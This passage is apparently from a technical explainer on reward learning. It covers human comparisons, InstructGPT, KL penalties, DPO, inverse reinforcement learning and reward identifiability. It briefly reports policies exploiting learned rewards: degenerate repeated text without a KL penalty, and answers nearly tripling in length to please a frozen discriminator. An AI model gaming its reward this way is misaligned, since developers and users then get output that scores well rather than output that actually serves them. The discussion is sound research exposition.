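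Collecting every comparison at the start did particularly badly and led to the endless rallies in Pong. A beginner at Pong loses points constantly and seldom wins one, so early clips probably contain plenty of evidence that losing a point is bad but very little that winning one is good. The resulting reward encourages a policy to keep the ball in play but not to finish the rally.

Single frames also worked much worse than clips. On the robot tasks, the team would have needed considerably more comparisons to get the same results from still images. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame. Very short clips saved little judging time because people still had to work out what was happening. For longer clips, judging time grew roughly in proportion to length. The team used the shortest clips for which this was true, which kept down the human time spent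 on each second of behaviour.

Choosing which pairs to ask about by how much the three networks disagreed worked worse on some tasks than choosing pairs at random. The researchers called the method a crude approximation and said that, ideally, they would estimate how much each answer would help the learner.

### Thirty-six dollars of labour

Christiano and colleagues also worked out what an Atari run cost. About 5,000 comparisons took roughly 5 hours, or 3.6 seconds each, which came to $36 at the American minimum wage. In terms of the formula for supervision cost:

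C = 5,000 comparisons × 0.001 hours × $7.25 an hour ≈ $36

The computing cost about $25, for a day on a rented machine priced at $700 a month. This was already similar to the cost of the human feedback, so the team concluded that reducing the feedback further would bring diminishing returns. Halving the number of comparisons would have saved $18 out of a total of $61.

This conclusion holds only when judgements are cheap. Almost anyone can tell within four seconds which of two clips shows better play in a simple game. If a specialist paid $100 an hour needed ten minutes for each comparison, the same 5,000 comparisons would cost about $83,000, and halving their number would be well worth the effort.

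### From clips to written answers

For a language model, people compare two answers to the same *prompt*, the text that a user types in, instead of two clips. InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI built from its earlier model GPT-3, made this method widely known. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained them using the usual sequence of imitation, reward modelling and reinforcement learning.

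The first stage is supervised. A newly pretrained model has learned to predict the next piece of text on a web page, not to follow requests. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. This gives later stages a policy whose answers are worth comparing. Written answers usually cost more than comparisons, according to Zeng and colleagues, so developers have a reason to switch to comparisons once the model is good enough.

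Next comes the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues took a supervised model and replaced its last layer, which predicts text, with one that outputs a single number. They then trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = − average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where x is the prompt, y_w the answer that the person preferred and y_l the one they rejected.

To get more from each contractor's time, the team asked contractors to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which produced between 6 and 36 comparisons at once. These comparisons overlap heavily because each answer appears in several of them. When the team shuffled them as if they were independent, the reward model began to memorise its training data after a single pass. Keeping all the comparisons from one prompt together during training solved the problem and reduced the computation needed. Thirty-six comparisons from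 one ranking therefore provide less information than 36 from separate prompts, but they take much less time to collect.

The contractors agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time. Reward models were 72.4 per cent accurate at predicting the choices of contractors whose comparisons they had been trained on, and 69.6 per cent accurate for other contractors. That small drop suggests that the models had learned something about the contractors' shared standards as well as individual tastes. But all the contractors worked from the same instructions, and Ouyang and colleagues stress that the result reflects the preferences of a specific group, not human values in general.

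In the last stage, the policy answered about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, and the reward model scored the answers. People preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 in 85 per cent of cases. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, so a modest amount of human judgement improved the answers for these users more than a hundredfold increase in size did.

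Most of the comparisons used answers from the supervised models, and only some used answers from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. InstructGPT therefore relied much less on on-policy feedback than seems wise given the Pong experiment. This was possible partly because the team kept the policy from changing too much.

### A penalty for drifting

The current formulation, as Zeng and colleagues give it, trains the policy π to maximise the average of

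r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the starting model has a penalty of 2.3β. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the penalty is β times the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

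Without this penalty, a policy can produce outputs unlike anything the judges saw. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) gives samples from a model trained without the penalty on a simulated reward for sentiment. Asked to continue a sentence from a love story, the model produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly". Such text could score well only because the reward had never been trained on anything like it.

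The best possible policy under this objective has an exact formula:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The policy keeps the starting model's preferences and tilts them towards answers with high reward. Suppose there are only two answers, which the starting model gives equally often, and that one has a reward 1 higher than the other. With β = 1, the best policy gives the better answer 73 per cent of the time. With β = 0.5 it does so 88 per cent of the time, and with β = 0.1 almost always. An answer that the starting model would never give remains at zero, whatever its reward.

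Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and preserves some variety in its answers. In effect, the penalty partly replaces new human judgements, because a policy that stays near its starting point keeps producing the kind of answer that people have already compared. However, it also prevents the policy from improving by doing something very different. A small β lets the policy improve more but also exploit the reward model's mistakes more.

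A language model can give too many different answers for anyone to calculate the best policy directly, so developers approximate it with reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues used *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy and needs an extra network to estimate the expected reward. A more recent alternative, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), doesn't need that network. The policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets credit according to how far its score is above or below the group's average.

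### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the best policy can also run in reverse. If a policy is the best one for some reward, its probabilities reveal that reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The awkward term is Z(x), which is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. This leaves a loss that contains only the policy and the starting model:

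loss = − average of log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the policy on this loss. Suppose β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. The policy then implies an 80 per cent chance that a person would choose the preferred answer. If people choose it more often than that, training raises its probability further relative to that of the rejected answer. Pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly have the most influence. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

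DPO is simpler than PPO and uses less memory and computing. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it matched or outperformed PPO-based training at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding single-turn conversations. But it does not reduce the cost of collecting the original comparisons, and it does not produce a separate reward model that could apply them to new answers.

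Zeng and colleagues use a small example to show how DPO can fail. The starting model gives answers A and B half the time each and never gives C. The only data are comparisons in which people prefer A to B. DPO's loss reaches its minimum when B's probability is zero, even if some of the remaining probability goes to C. The trained policy may therefore give C, which nobody has judged. Reinforcement learning with the penalty cannot produce C, because the starting model gave it zero probability. Real models give almost every answer some small probability, so the difference is smaller in practice, but the example shows why DPO needs comparisons that cover most of what the policy might say.

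The reward that DPO learns implicitly also seems to transfer poorly. Zeng and colleagues trained a separate Bradley-Terry reward model and a DPO policy on the same comparisons, then tested both on a benchmark of answer pairs. The reward model picked the better answer 71 per cent of the time, while the reward implied by the DPO policy did so 51 per cent of the time, close to chance. They also cite an experiment on a dataset of conversations about helpful and harmless behaviour, in which an AI judge preferred PPO's answers in 42 per cent of cases and DPO's in 30 per cent, with the rest tied. These results come from particular models and datasets, and the original DPO experiments favoured DPO, so neither method is always better.

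One remedy is to run DPO in rounds with fresh answers from the current policy, as Sun and colleagues did. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes such methods as a response to the mismatch between stored answers and those the policy now gives. This brings back the need for fresh judgements, from people or from a model that stands in for them. *Large Language Model Post-Training* points out that the judge can still only compare answers the policy writes, so the new data will not include good answers that the policy never gives.

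Running DPO in rounds, with new answers each time, usually works better than running it once. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) ran controlled experiments and found that a key reason is the separate preference model that labels those answers. Zhang then trained such a model on stored comparisons and used its predicted probabilities to train the policy, without any new rounds of answers. This performed about as well as DPO in rounds and took about 42 per cent less training time.

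## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) treats every step of a demonstration as evidence about the reward, because at each step the person chose one action over the others available. A taxi driver crossing a city may pass fifty junctions and reveal a preference at each one, without stopping to answer a question.

### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

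*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) quotes Stuart Russell's 1998 definition of the problem. The algorithm receives a record of an agent's behaviour in various circumstances and of what the agent could sense, along with a model of the environment. It must determine the reward function the agent is optimising.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Ng and Russell, formalized the problem of inferring a reward from demonstrations using a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of a task with many steps. The model consists of states, actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the best policy for a given reward. Ng and Russell reversed this by taking a policy, assuming it was the best one, and looking for the reward.

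Write V(s) for the total reward that the observed policy can expect from state s onwards. The policy is optimal if no other action would lead, on average, to better states:

average V after the observed action ≥ average V after action a, for every state and every action a

Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derive this condition from the usual definition of an optimal policy. The reward for the present state drops out because it is the same whichever action comes next. For example, if someone holding a dirty plate walks to the sink, standing at the sink with the plate must lead to at least as much expected reward as standing at the bin or the sofa with it.

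V is a weighted sum of the rewards in the states that the agent later visits under the policy, so each inequality is linear in the unknown rewards, and linear programming can solve thousands of them together. But a reward of zero everywhere satisfies them all, and so do many other rewards. Ng and Russell chose among them by favoring rewards that make the observed action much better than the next best one, and by penalizing large rewards.

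This version of the problem assumes that the algorithm knows what the person would do in every state and that the person never makes a mistake. Ng and Russell also gave an algorithm that works from a limited sample of recorded behaviour, which is all anyone has in practice.

### Matching feature totals

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known *features* of each state, such as which lane a car is in or whether it has just hit something:

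R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

The designer supplies the features φ, but the weights w are unknown. A *feature total* is the sum of a feature's values over a whole drive, with later moments counting for less. A policy's expected reward is the weighted sum of its average feature totals. If the learner matches the driver's average total for every feature, such as time in the right lane and number of collisions, it does as well as the driver under any weights. The learner can therefore succeed without finding the driver's true weights.

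The algorithm gets there in a loop:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy so far by the widest margin.
3. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning on those weights.
4. Calculate the new policy's feature totals, and go back to step 2 unless the margin is already small.

The loop produces a set of policies. Either a person looks through them and picks a good one, or the algorithm chooses among them at random, with probabilities that make the average totals match the expert's.

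Abbeel and Ng also proved how many demonstrations are enough. Let η be the shortfall one is willing to accept, as a share of the largest possible total reward, and δ the acceptable chance of failure. With k features, it is enough to have

m ≥ (2k / η²) × log(2k / δ)

demonstrations. The number of states doesn't appear in this formula, and neither does the complexity of the expert's policy. An enormous task needs no more demonstrations than a tiny one if the same few features describe what matters in both. On the other hand, halving the acceptable shortfall quadruples the number. With 15 features, a shortfall of 10 per cent and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the formula asks for about 19,000 demonstrations.

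That number is enough to guard against unrepresentative demonstrations under any possible weights, but the experiments needed far fewer. In a driving simulator with 15 features, one of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The car always moved faster than the traffic, so the driver had to steer around other cars, hit them or leave the road. This table compares two of the styles, with each feature total given as a share of driving time.

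| | Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | Hit as many cars as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions: driver | 0% | 11.7% |
| Collisions: learned policy | 0.01% | 13.3% |
| Right lane: driver | 59.8% | 47.0% |
| Right lane: learned policy | 60.4% | 57.6% |
| Weight on collisions | −0.077 | +0.234 |

The learned policies visibly reproduced all five styles, though there was no true reward to score them by. The weights mostly made sense too, but for a driver who stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars, the algorithm inferred a very slight liking for collisions. Supervision took more than the two minutes of driving, because a person also had to inspect the results of 30 rounds of training to choose each final policy.

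### Allowing for mistakes

An expert who makes one bad turn can leave Ng and Russell's inequalities with no useful solution. Ramachandran and Amir replaced the perfect expert with one who usually chooses well:

P(action a in state s) is proportional to e^(αQ(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the expert can expect from taking action a in state s and then acting optimally. α measures how reliable the expert is. When α is zero, the expert acts at random, and when it is large, the expert almost always takes the best action.

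The method starts with a *prior*, a probability for each possible reward function before seeing any behaviour, and multiplies it by the probability of the demonstrated actions under that function. Suppose a driver keeps choosing the quieter of two roads. The driver may dislike traffic, which would make the quieter road better by 1, or care only about distance, which would make the roads equally good. If these hypotheses start out equally likely and α is 1, one choice of the quieter road raises the probability of the first to 59 per cent, and five choices raise it to 87 per cent. With α at 3, five choices raise it to 96 per cent. Assuming that the expert is more reliable therefore reduces the number of demonstrations needed, provided that the assumption is correct.

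The result is a probability for every reward function, but a robot still has to choose how to act. Ramachandran and Amir proved that it does best by averaging the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities, and acting optimally for that average. They tested their method on random tasks with between 10 and 1,000 states, using simulated experts that had stopped learning early or looked only a limited number of steps ahead. It came closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's method, and its policies lost less reward.

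The prior can also replace some demonstrations. In an adventure game, whether a door is locked stops mattering once the player has the treasure, so states that differ only slightly tend to have related rewards. A designer who builds this relationship into the prior doesn't need a player to demonstrate it.

### The maximum-entropy rule

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, went back to feature totals. Many different mixtures of behaviour can have the same totals, and Abbeel and Ng gave no reason to prefer one of them. Ziebart and colleagues chose the mixture with the highest *entropy*, which spreads probability over the possible paths as evenly as the totals allow. In a world where actions have certain results, this leads to a simple rule:

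P(path) = e^(reward of the path) / Z

where Z is the sum of e^(reward) over all possible paths. If there are only two paths, this is the Bradley-Terry model. A demonstration is then like a comparison in which one path beats every other path that the person could have taken.

Fitting the reward means choosing the weights that make the demonstrated paths as probable as possible, that is, maximising

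L(w) = sum of log P(path) over the demonstrated paths

The slope, or gradient, of this quantity has a convenient form. Per demonstration, it is

average feature totals in the demonstrations − average feature totals that the model expects

If the drivers used motorways more than the model predicts, training raises the weight on motorways. Training stops when the predicted totals match the drivers' totals, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also applies to the policy.

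Suppose a driver makes the same journey ten times, taking route A seven times, B twice and C once. If each route has its own reward and all three start equal, the model expects each route a third of the time. The gradient is +0.37 for A, −0.13 for B and −0.23 for C, so A's reward rises and the others fall until the model predicts 70, 20 and 10 per cent. At that point

reward(A) − reward(B) = log(7/2) ≈ 1.25

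reward(A) − reward(C) = log(7/1) ≈ 1.95

These gaps say nothing yet about other roads. For that, the routes need features:

| Route | Minutes | Left turns | Trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| B | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 4 | 1 |

B differs from A only by two extra minutes, so each minute lowers the reward by about 0.63. C has three extra left turns, each of which lowers the reward by about 0.65. Now suppose the city opens a new route, D, which takes 11 minutes and has no left turns. Compared with A, the extra minute lowers D's reward by 0.63, and having one fewer left turn raises it by 0.65. The model predicts that the driver will take D on 42 per cent of trips and A on 41 per cent, although nobody has driven D yet.

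However, the driver made only ten trips. If they had taken C instead of A on one of them, the estimated penalty for a left turn would have fallen from 0.65 to 0.37.

Ziebart's maximum-entropy rule assigns probabilities to whole paths, whereas Ramachandran and Amir's rule assigns them to single actions. If two of three equally good routes start down the same road, the maximum-entropy rule gives each route a probability of one third. An action-by-action rule splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the route that branches off alone gets half and the other two get a quarter each. On the way home, where the routes branch differently, it may give the same three routes different probabilities.

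Ziebart and colleagues tested the rule on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, which covered more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments. They described each path with 22 features, which measured its mileage on each kind of road and counted each kind of turn. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the route of each of the other 7,403 trips from its start and destination.

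| Method | Average share of the route predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% of the route correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning, an earlier IRL method | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-by-action rule | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Assuming that drivers take the fastest route already works fairly well, and learning their preferences added about six percentage points.

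Calculating the model's expected feature totals is the difficult part, because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing every path by using an algorithm that works backwards from the destination to find how likely each turn is, then forwards from the start to find how often the driver is expected to visit each road. Their method is only approximate when actions have uncertain results. A later version, *maximum causal entropy* IRL, handles this uncertainty correctly by letting each choice depend only on what has happened so far. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Gleave and Toyer called it the most popular formulation of IRL.

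### Adversarial versions

A language model or a robot with a camera has too many possible paths for such calculations. Adversarial methods instead train two networks against each other. A *discriminator* learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the policy's, and the policy earns reward for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. Both keep training, so the discriminator has to find subtler differences as the policy improves. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced the best-known version, *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), in 2016, and Zeng and colleagues describe a variant for text. The reward measures how the expert differs from the current policy, so this signal weakens as the policy gets closer to the expert. If the policy matched the expert perfectly, the discriminator could do no better than chance, and its score would carry no information about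 what the expert wanted.

### Why a goal can need fewer demonstrations than a habit

Copying is less reliable on long tasks, because a mistake may take the policy somewhere the recordings never covered. Suppose a cloned policy has a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake at each step. If it always recovers at once, a task of 100 steps contains one bad step on average. If it never recovers from its first mistake, the average is about 37. In a task of 10 steps, the policy that never recovers would average only about half a bad step, so making the task ten times longer produces about seventy times as many bad steps. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that the harm from copying errors can grow with the square of the task's length.

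More demonstrations help by making the first mistake rarer. IRL also helps, because reinforcement learning on the inferred reward lets the policy make its own mistakes and practise recovering from them without an expert present. This works only if the reward is sensible in states that the expert never visited. For example, a driver who never skids gives no direct evidence about skidding, but if the features include distance from the kerb and from other cars, the weights learned in normal driving still apply in a skid.

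A goal can also be much simpler than the behaviour it produces. Abbeel and Ng tested this on a 128 by 128 grid, where the learner had to collect rewards but 30 per cent of its moves sent it in a random direction. The rewards lay in a few of 64 large regions, so the algorithm had to find 64 weights, whereas copying the expert required knowing what to do on each of 16,384 squares. IRL came close to the expert after only a few demonstrations, while a policy that copied the expert on squares seen in the demonstrations and moved at random elsewhere needed far more. IRL needed even fewer demonstrations when it was told in advance which regions held rewards.

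The comparison somewhat favored the IRL learner, which knew the probabilities of moving from square to square and could plan with them, while the copier had only the recordings. Someone had also made a good choice of features by using regions. Abbeel and Ng note that a separate feature for every combination of state and action could represent any reward. On this grid, that would mean 65,536 features, and since their bound rises with the number of features, the guaranteed saving would disappear. Some of the apparent efficiency of learning from demonstrations therefore comes from the human knowledge used to choose the features.

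The case against copying may also be weaker for language models. Zeng and colleagues report a recent result that copying need not get worse on long tasks if training minimises its loss exactly. Nobody can guarantee exact minimisation for a neural network, and Zeng and colleagues know of no work on how much the remaining error matters. Text is also a simpler environment than a road, because writing a word only adds that word to the page.

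### More computing and a theory of human choice

Behaviour cloning takes one round of ordinary training, whereas Abbeel and Ng's algorithm solved a complete reinforcement learning problem in every round and ran 30 rounds for each driving style. Ramachandran and Amir's method requires computing the optimal policy for each reward function it considers, although it saves time by adjusting the previous policy instead of starting again. This extra training is worthwhile when expert time is expensive and simulation is not, but it is a poor choice for a robot that can practise only in the real world, where somebody has to watch it and repair what it breaks.

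IRL also needs a theory of how people choose. The methods above assume that people pursue their goal sensibly, apart from random slips. Random slips average out over many demonstrations, but systematic errors don't. Zeng and colleagues point out that such models assume the person knows every available option. If route D had been open all along but the driver had never heard of it, ten trips without D would look like strong dislike. With a separate reward for each route, fitting the model would lower D's reward without limit. More trips by the same driver would only increase the algorithm's confidence in this wrong estimate.

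Comparisons avoid this problem because the person sees both options. Learning from them still requires a theory of how someone picks between two things on a screen, but this is modest compared with a theory of demonstrations, which has to cover everything the person knew, planned and was able to do.

### Demonstrations meant to teach

Ordinary IRL assumes that the demonstrator is just doing the task while the robot watches. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models the two as partners in a game. Both are rewarded according to the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. This gives the person a reason to behave informatively and the robot a reason to learn.

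In this game, doing the task perfectly is not always the best way to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to navigate a grid that has two areas of high reward. If an expert goes straight to the better area and stays there, the robot learns little about the rest of the grid. A demonstration that visits both areas earns less reward but lets the robot estimate the reward more accurately.

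The same applies to the table robot. Someone who clears the table every evening may go months without showing the robot what to do about a half-finished jigsaw. To teach it, they can put a jigsaw there on purpose and clear the plates from around it. This one demonstration teaches the robot as much as many ordinary ones, and the robot can learn faster still by asking about the cases it finds unclear.

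In the formula C = n × t × w, teaching reduces n but may increase t, since the person has to plan what to show. The person also needs some idea of what the robot will conclude. If the robot mistakes a lesson for ordinary behavior, it may infer that the person prefers a detour that was only meant to teach it something. The cheapest demonstrations are recordings of people who were only doing their jobs, like the Pittsburgh taxi drivers, and these can't be used for teaching because the people weren't choosing what to show a robot.

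### Rewards from written answers

Developers of language models usually collect comparisons separately from demonstrations. But they can also get comparisons from the demonstrations by assuming that the expert's answer is better than the model's. *Self-play fine-tuning*, which Zeng and colleagues describe, trains a model on such pairs with a loss much like DPO's, then repeats the process with new answers from the improved model.

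*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) uses the same assumption to learn an explicit reward. Its method, PARED, reduces every answer to eight numbers: a score for helpfulness, a score for harmlessness, the answer's length, and the weight it gives to each of five topics. A simple discriminator learns to tell expert answers from the policy's answers using only these numbers, their squares and their products. An answer gets a higher reward the more it resembles the expert's. Because the features have names, a developer can see what raises the reward.

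Despite the title, the demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, which answered each question once for adults and once for children. The policy was Qwen2.5-3B, a small model. Another AI model judged how often the trained policy's answers beat those Qwen2.5-3B gave before training, excluding ties.

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 79.0% | 57.9% |
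| PARED without imitation | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Imitation, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |

In both cases, PARED produced a better model than plain imitation did from the same demonstrations, though with 4,000 demonstrations the model had to be trained by imitation first. But 500 demonstrations with PARED still gave a much worse model than 4,000 with plain imitation.

PARED also kept the reward up to date without further help from the expert. When Wiliński and colleagues fitted the discriminator once and then froze it, the policy learned to write longer answers because they scored higher. The average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 *tokens* (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and the win rate fell to 58.1 per cent. Refitting the discriminator on the policy's latest answers kept the length near 650 tokens. This refitting reused the old demonstrations, whereas a reward model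 trained on comparisons would have needed new judgements.

PARED used no new comparisons, but it is hard to say how many it saved because the experiment did not include a model trained on human comparisons. Its DPO baseline, which reached 82.0 per cent after imitation, used GPT-5.1's answers as the winners and the policy's own answers as the losers. The helpfulness and harmlessness scores came from another AI model, Gemma 3 27B, so two of the eight features already contained judgements about what makes a good answer. With Gemma 3 4B as the policy, training on the plain average of those two scores after imitation won 75.9 per cent of the time and PARED only 61.8 per cent, so in that case the demonstrations added nothing useful to the scores.

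### Rewards for each step of a solution

Checking the final answer to a mathematics problem can show that a model's solution is wrong, but not where it went wrong. A *process reward model* scores every step. Training one on human labels for each step takes a lot of supervision, since a 40-step solution may need 40 judgements from someone who can follow the argument.

In *rePIRL*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) infer the step scores from complete expert solutions, without step labels or comparisons. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write four solutions to each of 7,000 mathematics problems and 7,000 programming problems. The reward model learns to score Claude's solutions above the policy's failed attempts, and the policy learns from those scores. Training alternates between the two, as in adversarial IRL. The policy's correct solutions are also used as expert examples, to keep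 training stable.

The main runs also rewarded correct final answers, with 10 to 20 times as much weight as the step scores. This table gives average accuracy on five mathematics and two programming benchmarks.

| | Qwen2.5-3B, maths | Qwen2.5-3B, coding | Qwen3-4B, maths | Qwen3-4B, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.4% | 22.5% | 30.5% | 34.0% |
| Copying the expert solutions | 20.6% | 21.4% | 25.7% | 31.5% |
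| Reinforcement learning on correctness alone | 31.7% | 24.1% | 38.4% | 35.5% |
| rePIRL | 33.5% | 27.7% | 41.6% | 39.8% |

Copying Claude's solutions raised a few individual benchmark scores but lowered both models' average accuracy in both subjects, while rePIRL raised all four averages. rePIRL also beat training on correctness alone, which is the fair comparison, by between 1.8 and 4.3 percentage points. Most of the smallest gain comes from the AIME competition, where the difference between 10 and 3.3 per cent is only two problems out of 30. The programming gains are more convincing. rePIRL required more computing, and training the smaller model on mathematics took 13.3 hours instead of 9.

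Wu and colleagues also trained the policy on the step scores alone, without rewarding correctness, and it still improved considerably on the model it started from. In another test, they froze the finished reward model and used it to train a new policy on different mathematics problems. This worked about as well as training on correct answers. The second result is more interesting for the cost of supervision, since many tasks have expert examples but no automatic check. However, the test covered only mathematics, and the reward model had learned with the help of an answer checker.

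rePIRL removes the need to label steps, but it uses 28,000 complete solutions in each subject. It does not reduce the number of human comparisons, because training on problems with checkable answers already needed none. A stronger model can write the solutions cheaply, whereas a person taking ten minutes on each would need about 4,700 hours for the mathematics alone. At the same rate, a person would need about 670 hours to write PARED's 4,000 answers, enough time to make 40,000 comparisons at a minute each.

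## What choices and behaviour leave undetermined

A learned reward can be wrong because it rests on too little data, like the penalty for a left turn estimated from one driver's ten trips. A thousand trips would give an accurate estimate, but some questions about a reward stay open no matter how many trips the driver makes or how many comparisons people answer. In that case, the reward function is not *identifiable* from that kind of data, meaning that even an unlimited amount would not single it out.

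### Different rewards, same behaviour

A reward of zero everywhere fits every demonstration, because no behaviour earns more than any other. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step leaves the best behaviour unchanged if every attempt lasts equally long, because every total changes by the same amount. If the robot can choose when to stop, adding a point per step would encourage longer attempts, and subtracting one would encourage shorter attempts.

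*Reward shaping* is harder to spot. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole attempt, the potential of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping never changes which policies are optimal.

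Suppose the table robot earns 10 for putting a plate in the sink. Holding a plate has a potential of 6, every other state has a potential of zero, and γ is 1.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a plate | 0 | 6 |
| Put it in the sink | 10 | 4 |
| Put it back on the table | 0 | −6 |

Both versions of the reward give 10 for a cleared plate and nothing for a plate that the robot lifts and puts back. No demonstration can rule out the shaped version, even though it seems to imply that the owner values lifted plates in themselves. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states more generally that behaviour determines the reward only up to shaping, "regardless of how rich the data is".

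### What each kind of evidence settles

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what each kind of data leaves undetermined about the reward. They assumed that the data is unlimited and that people's choices exactly fit the learning algorithm's model of them. The table omits situations that can never arise.

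| Unlimited data of this kind | What stays open |
|---|---|
| Perfect behaviour | Everything except which actions are best |
| Behaviour with random slips | Shaping, and how an action's reward divides among its chance results |
| Comparisons of whole attempts, with random slips | Shaping that gives all starting states the same potential |
| Comparisons of clips of any length, with random slips | Nothing |
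| Comparisons of clips, with no slips | The scale of the rewards, and in some tasks almost everything except their order |

Comparing two clips reveals only the difference in their total reward. Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change that difference if the clips are the same length, so the constant can be detected only by comparing clips of different lengths.

If a person never made a mistake when comparing outcomes, their choices would reveal only a ranking. For example, they might prefer that a robot clear a table quickly rather than slowly, and slowly rather than break a plate. That ranking doesn't show whether saving a minute is worth a one-in-twenty risk of breaking something, and the robot needs that information before it stacks the plates.

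The result for clips of any length also depends on the judge valuing only what happens in the clip. A person will probably prefer a clip of the robot lifting a plate to one of it standing idle, because a lifted plate usually goes to the sink. Both clips are worth zero under the original reward, so the judge's answers fit the shaped reward better, even though the judge only cares about cleared plates.

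This ambiguity does not matter if every reward that fits the data leads to the same behaviour. Skalse and colleagues show that this is usually true when the aim is to find the best policy for the environment the data came from, though comparisons made without mistakes are an exception. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe the largest published use of IRL they know of, in which Google Maps learned a reward with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Google Maps recommends routes on the roads those trips were made on, so rewards that fit the trips equally well should mostly lead to the same recommendations.

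Using a reward inferred from behaviour in a new environment is riskier. Someone who throws napkins at a bin from across the room might hit it half the time. The throws may show that a throw is worth 5 on average, but that average fits both a reward of 10 for a hit and 0 for a miss, and a reward of 0 for a hit and 10 for a miss. In a room with a bin too wide to miss, a robot with the first reward would throw every napkin, and a robot with the second would have no reason to throw any. Skalse and colleagues proved that this can happen with every action whose results differ between the two environments, if the reward depends on the result. Watching more throws in the first room would never show which reward is right, but a judge could settle the question by comparing a clip of a hit with a clip of a miss.

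Economists often have the same difficulty when they predict what people would do under an untried policy. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past data hardly shows how people would respond to a lower tax. Researchers inferred car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then simulated the alternatives. Such a forecast depends on both the data and the assumptions used to pick one reward from those that fit the data.

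### A chess player who loses

These results assume that people choose perfectly or make random errors of a known kind. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

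Take a chess player who loses most games. Suppose the observer knows which move the player would make in every possible position, so there is nothing more to learn by watching. All of these explanations fit:

| What the player wants | How the player chooses | What a helpful machine would do |
|---|---|---|
| To win | Looks two moves ahead | Suggest better moves |
| To lose | Looks two moves ahead, then picks the move that seems worst for losing | Suggest blunders |
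| To make exactly these moves | Perfectly | Leave the player alone |
| Nothing | By fixed habit | Anything |

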